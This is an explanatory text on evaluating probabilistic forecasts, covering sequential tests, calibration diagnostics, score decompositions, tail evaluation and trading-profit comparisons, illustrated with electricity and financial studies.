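Sequential methods allow for repeated looks. Frazier and Poskitt (2025), in *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection*, accumulate the differences between the scores of two methods, A and B, in

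C = exp(total score of A − total score of B).

They choose A if C falls to a lower boundary, choose B if it rises to an upper boundary, and otherwise wait for another observation. With log scores, C is a likelihood ratio, and the procedure resembles Wald's sequential test from the 1940s. With pinball losses, C depends on the units. A total lead of €3 gives a C of about 20, but the same lead in cents gives exp(300), so the trader would have to rescale the differences before setting boundaries.

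Frazier and Poskitt prove that the procedure eventually stops under weak conditions. But the boundaries that guarantee given error rates depend on unknown features of the data, so in practice Frazier and Poskitt use *e-values*. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic with an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. If each evening's factor has this property given everything that came before, the running product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 under a true hypothesis, however often the trader checks it. If her data run out before C reaches a boundary, she can choose whichever method is ahead, but Frazier and Poskitt warn that this can raise the error rates considerably.

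In simulations of interval forecasts, *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) found that a method valid at every sample size, which lets a trader check the results at any time, needed two to three times as many observations as the Diebold–Mariano test to have the same power. A trader who can wait for a fixed date should write it down beforehand and test once.

### Three families and five years of electricity demand

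*From biased point forecasts of electricity demand to accurate predictive distributions* (Chęć, Uniejewski and Weron, 2026) shows that the distribution family can matter little once the rest of the model is good. The paper forecasts each day's hourly demand in Germany, Poland and New England at 9 a.m. the day before, and tests the forecasts on 1,831 days, from 27 December 2020 to the end of 2025.

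Grid operators publish their own demand forecasts, but these are often biased. Chęć and colleagues corrected them with a regression on 175 variables, including past demand, temperature forecasts and the operators' forecasts for all 24 hours. They fitted it with the lasso, a method that shrinks coefficients and sets many to zero. The correction lowered the average absolute error by 31% in Germany, 32% in Poland and 68% in New England.

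They then fitted the normal, Student's t and Johnson's SU with GAMLSS, using either the operators' forecasts or the corrected ones as inputs. In one version only the location parameter depended on the explanatory variables, and in the other the scale parameter did too. They kept the shape parameters constant because letting them vary hadn't improved the forecasts. The table gives the average pinball loss over the 99 percentiles, in megawatts, for the version in which the scale also varies.

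| Market | Inputs | Normal | Student's t | Johnson's SU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | operator's | 525.76 | 526.54 | 528.00 |
| Germany | corrected | 484.58 | 484.69 | 485.88 |
| Poland | operator's | 125.45 | 125.59 | 125.71 |
| Poland | corrected | 119.08 | 119.17 | 119.39 |
| New England | operator's | 60.96 | 60.60 | 60.71 |
| New England | corrected | 53.70 | 53.42 | 53.47 |

With the corrected inputs, the losses of the best and worst families in Germany differ by 0.3%. Better inputs alone lowered the normal distribution's loss by 7.8% there, by 5.1% in Poland and by 11.9% in New England. In each market, the improvement from better inputs was at least 20 times the gap between the families.

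Modelling the scale also mattered more than the choice of family in two of the markets. It lowered the normal distribution's loss from 488.20 to 484.58 in Germany and from 54.42 to 53.70 in New England. In Poland it raised the loss from 118.70 to 119.08.

Because the families might differ more in the tails, Chęć and colleagues also averaged the loss over only the 20 most extreme levels, from 0.01 to 0.10 and from 0.90 to 0.99. The next table gives the results with corrected inputs and a modelled scale. It adds a GARCH model, a normal distribution whose variance depends on the previous day's variance and squared error.

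| Market | Normal | Student's t | Johnson's SU | GARCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 195.23 | 195.36 | 195.46 | 194.78 |
| Poland | 46.86 | 46.92 | 46.87 | 47.40 |
| New England | 22.00 | 21.94 | 21.98 | 22.69 |

The gaps between the three families are even smaller here, at most 0.3%. The t and Johnson's SU can both come very close to the normal, so the three fitted distributions may have been nearly the same. In Germany, the GARCH model has the lowest loss, but it is also normal and differs only in how it forecasts the spread. As printed, its formula uses the error from the same hour of the previous day, which isn't yet known at 9 a.m. for the later hours. Its narrow lead may therefore come partly from information a real forecaster wouldn't have.

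For the Diebold–Mariano tests, Chęć and colleagues summed the losses over each day's 24 hours. No competing method significantly beat the GAMLSS models with a modelled scale, and GARCH's lead in Germany was not significant. Some differences between the three families were significant at the extreme quantile levels, but the better family depended on the market, and they concluded that none dominates. They tested 14 models against one another in three markets and mention no correction for the number of tests, so a few significant results could be due to chance.

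The normal did well even though the software fits by likelihood, which can put the normal at a disadvantage under the pinball loss. But the result may not hold for prices. Demand is the sum of millions of small decisions, while a shortage can raise prices to many times their usual level. In Abramova and Bunn's study of German price spreads, flexible families beat the normal far more often than not.

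### Checking the winner's probabilities

To check the winner's calibration, the trader can plot the same kind of histogram she used in drawing up the shortlist. It shows the *probability integral transform* (PIT), F(y), which is the forecast's probability of a price at or below the actual one. Under her normal forecast, a price of €100 has a PIT of 0.69 and one of €130 has a PIT of 0.98.

With 365 evenings and ten equal bins, a correct forecast should give a roughly flat histogram, with about 36 or 37 evenings in each bin. Chance alone will often leave a bin with as few as 26 evenings or as many as 47. If the trader stated a standard deviation of €10 when the true value was €20, the lowest and highest bins would each have about 95 evenings, making the histogram U-shaped. Forecasts that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and forecasts that are consistently too low produce too many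 values near 1.

Coverage by level gives much the same information in a form that is easier to use. For each quantile level, the trader plots the share of prices that fell below the forecast quantile. Gneiting and Resin (2022) note in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* that a flat PIT implies correct coverage for intervals between quantiles. If the forecasts are correct, usually between 87% and 93% of a year's prices will fall below the 90% quantile.

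At the 99% level, the same check has little power. A correct quantile has between one and seven exceedances in about 94% of years. But if the stated 99% quantile were really the 98% quantile, prices would be twice as likely to exceed it as the forecast implied, yet the count would still fall within that range more than half the time.

Both checks average over all evenings, so opposite errors can cancel. Suppose 98% of prices fall below the stated 90% quantile on still evenings and 82% do on windy ones. If still and windy evenings are equally common, overall coverage is exactly 90%, even though the stated quantile is too high on still evenings and too low on windy ones.

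Errors can even cancel across the whole distribution. Gneiting and Resin construct an example in which a forecaster divides the possible outcomes into low, middle and high intervals and assigns them one of three sets of probabilities, using each set equally often.

| Stated (low, middle, high) | True (low, middle, high) |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
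| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

The PIT is perfectly flat, and each interval's frequency matches the forecaster's average probability for it, yet all three statements are wrong. Someone who relied on the first would expect a high outcome 25% of the time but see one 40% of the time.

A *quantile reliability diagram* can reveal errors that vary with the size of the forecast. At the 90% level, the trader groups evenings with similar stated quantiles, say about €115, and finds the price that 90% of outcomes in the group fell below. If that price is €125, her forecasts near €115 are about €10 too low. She plots the observed quantile against the stated one for each group, and the points for a reliable forecast lie close to the diagonal.

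The result can depend on how she groups the evenings. Gneiting and Resin avoid this choice by using *isotonic regression*, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases. The algorithm sorts the evenings by forecast and merges neighbouring groups wherever a higher forecast would otherwise get a lower observed quantile. Their diagrams also include bands showing how far a reliable forecast could fall from the diagonal by chance.

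### Splitting the score

The same idea of correcting a forecast after the fact makes it possible to split a score into three parts. For one quantile level, the trader computes three average pinball losses:

- S is the loss of the forecasts as issued.
- S_C is the loss after recalibration, which replaces each forecast with a corrected value estimated from the outcomes.
- S_R is the loss of the best constant forecast, which is the same quantile of all the outcomes.

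*Miscalibration* is S − S_C, the loss that recalibration would remove. *Discrimination* is S_R − S_C, the gain from knowing which evenings will have higher prices. *Uncertainty* is S_R, which depends only on the outcomes. Therefore

S = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) applied the split to forecasts of the 1% quantile of daily returns on S&P 500 futures. Banks call this quantile the Value-at-Risk. The test period had 3,617 days, from 2008 to the start of 2022. The uncertainty was 5.579 for every forecast.

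| Forecast | Pinball loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Returns below the quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 2.3% |
| GARCH | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 1.8% |
| Historical simulation | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 1.3% |

The HAR model forecasts volatility from price movements within the day, while historical simulation uses the 1% quantile of the past 250 daily returns. Historical simulation was the best calibrated, but it had by far the highest loss because it reacts slowly when a crisis begins. HAR had the lowest loss, even though returns fell below its 1% quantile more than twice as often as they should have.

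Bank regulators check whether forecasts are calibrated. At the 5% significance level, historical simulation passed four of seven standard tests of Value-at-Risk forecasts, while HAR and GARCH failed all seven. Dimitriadis and Puke consider it a serious shortcoming that the regulators' rules could reject the most informative forecast and accept the least informative one.

A better response to the HAR result would be to fix the forecast. Recalibration would have lowered its loss to about 3.75, although that figure is a little optimistic because the correction uses the same outcomes that are used to score the forecast. Replacing HAR's normal errors with a heavier-tailed family might not have been enough, since returns also fell below the 1% quantile of another model, which used a t distribution, 2.0% of the time. Dimitriadis and Puke had fitted both models only once, on data from 2000 to 2007,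 so outdated parameters may have contributed as much to the problem as the choice of family.

The split helps the trader decide what to work on. If her winner has high miscalibration, she should look at its scale, its shape or how often she refits it. If its discrimination is low, she needs better explanatory variables, and changing the family is unlikely to help. To split her whole score, she can repeat the split at all 99 levels and average each part.

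Plotting discrimination against miscalibration can help compare several forecasts at once. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) does this for weather forecasts. Forecasts with equal scores lie on the same diagonal line, and their positions along it show how they differ in discrimination and miscalibration.

Until recently, forecasters had no good way to tell whether a difference in one of these parts was due to chance. Dimitriadis and Puke recalibrate with a straight line, a + b × forecast, fitted by minimising the pinball loss. The possible lines include the original forecast (a = 0, b = 1) and every constant (b = 0). The fitted line therefore can't have a higher loss than any of these on the same data, so neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative. Isotonic regression has the same property, but it can overfit, and its behaviour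 in time series is less well understood.

They then derive tests of whether two forecasts are equally miscalibrated or discriminate equally well. The usual normal approximation fails if both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so they combine it with separate tests for that case. This combination makes the procedure cautious. Even so, in simulations with 500 observations, their tests detected differences confined to one part of the score more often than the Diebold–Mariano test did.

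Dimitriadis and Puke used squared error to compare inflation forecasts from professional forecasters and ordinary consumers over 154 quarters. The overall difference was not significant (p = 0.28). The two groups were about equally well calibrated, but the professionals discriminated significantly better (p = 0.04).

### Looking at the tails

An average over 99 percentiles can hide a family's failure in the tails, so the trader should also plot the loss at each percentile. The percentage difference from the normal distribution's loss is easier to read than the raw losses, which are small at both ends for every family. She can also use the tail weights described earlier, as long as she fixes them in advance.

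Putting more weight on the tails doesn't add data there. *Comparing tail forecasts* concludes that the effective sample size in such comparisons is the number of exceedances. In its simulations of interval forecasts, the Diebold–Mariano test with normal critical values wrongly favoured the narrower interval more than twice as often as it should have in every design where that interval had fewer than 25 expected misses. A central 98% interval takes about 1,250 evenings, or nearly three and a half years, to reach 25 expected misses.

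An extreme case shows the reason. Over 100 evenings, there is a 37% chance that no price exceeds a correct 99% quantile. If no price exceeds a rival forecast's somewhat lower quantile either, the rival scores a little better every evening. The differentials then hardly vary, so the standard error is tiny and the test result clearly favours the forecast that understates the risk.

Scoring only the evenings with extreme prices rewards forecasters who exaggerate. Lerch and colleagues simulated partly predictable outcomes that followed a standard normal distribution overall. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part and forecast the correct distribution. The unconditional forecaster always forecast the standard normal. The extremist knew as much as the perfect forecaster but shifted every forecast up by 2.5.

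| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% only | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

When only the highest 5% of outcomes are scored, the extremist looks best, and the log score gives the same order. The threshold-weighted CRPS, which here puts all its weight on values above 1.64 (the start of the highest 5%), also counts the extremist's false alarms and ranks the perfect forecaster first again. Lerch and colleagues found that the extremist's advantage disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because the perfect forecaster then predicts most extremes. Electricity price spikes are seldom that predictable.

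The trader can still examine difficult evenings separately if she selects them using information she had beforehand. For instance, she could score all five families on every evening with a low wind forecast and high expected demand, whatever the price turned out to be.

### From scores to trading profits

A lower pinball loss doesn't always bring a higher profit. Serafin and Uniejewski (2024) tested this in *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions*, using a simulated battery in the German day-ahead market and prices from 2015 to 2023. They considered nine ways of producing 99 percentiles from point forecasts. One assumed that the errors follow a Johnson's SU distribution, while others used past errors directly or quantile regression.

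Each day, the battery's owner picks the hours with the lowest and highest median forecasts. In the cheap hour she bids to buy at the upper end of a prediction interval, and in the expensive hour she offers to sell at the lower end. With an 80% interval, these limits are the 90% quantile of the cheap hour and the 10% quantile of the expensive one. The battery loses energy when it charges and when it discharges, so the profit from one megawatt-hour is

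0.9 × selling price − buying price/0.9.

Buying at €40 and selling at €120 earns €63.6. If the market accepts only one of the two orders, the battery ends the day empty or full, and the owner has to place an extra order at the next day's market price.

Serafin and Uniejewski compared six criteria for choosing among the nine models. Four were pinball losses: over all hours and levels, for the two trading quantiles together, and for the buying and selling quantiles separately. The other two were interval coverage over all hours and in the two trading hours. Under each criterion, the owner traded each day on the forecasts of the model with the best recent record. Serafin and Uniejewski repeated this for intervals from 50% to 98%.

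Choosing by coverage in the trading hours earned the highest average profit per megawatt-hour at almost every interval width. Among the pinball criteria, the average over all hours and levels did best, especially for intervals between 50% and 70%. It did better than two criteria that used exactly the quantiles that set the orders. A criterion based on one quantile a day is very noisy, since a month of data has only about three misses of a 90% quantile.

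The winning criterion counts a day as a success only if the buying price is below the upper limit and the selling price is above the lower one, which is exactly when the market accepts both orders. Coverage in the trading hours therefore almost directly measures whether the strategy worked. The pinball loss penalizes a one-cent miss very little, but the order fails whether the price misses the limit by one cent or by €50.

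The study covers only one market and one strategy, and it reports profits only in a graph, without a significance test. Serafin and Uniejewski don't define the "best" coverage, which could mean the highest or the closest to the stated level. If it means the highest, the criterion favours wide intervals. They also give the period for judging recent performance as 30 days in one place and 182 in another. Profit per megawatt-hour ignores how much the owner trades, so a model that leads to a few very profitable trades could look better than one that earns more in total.

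A trader who uses her forecasts for one known decision can run a similar test. She can apply her bidding rule to the held-out evenings with each family's forecasts, then use the Diebold–Mariano test on the daily differences in profit. Profits vary a lot from day to day, so she may need several years of data to detect a difference that she could detect with the pinball loss in one year.
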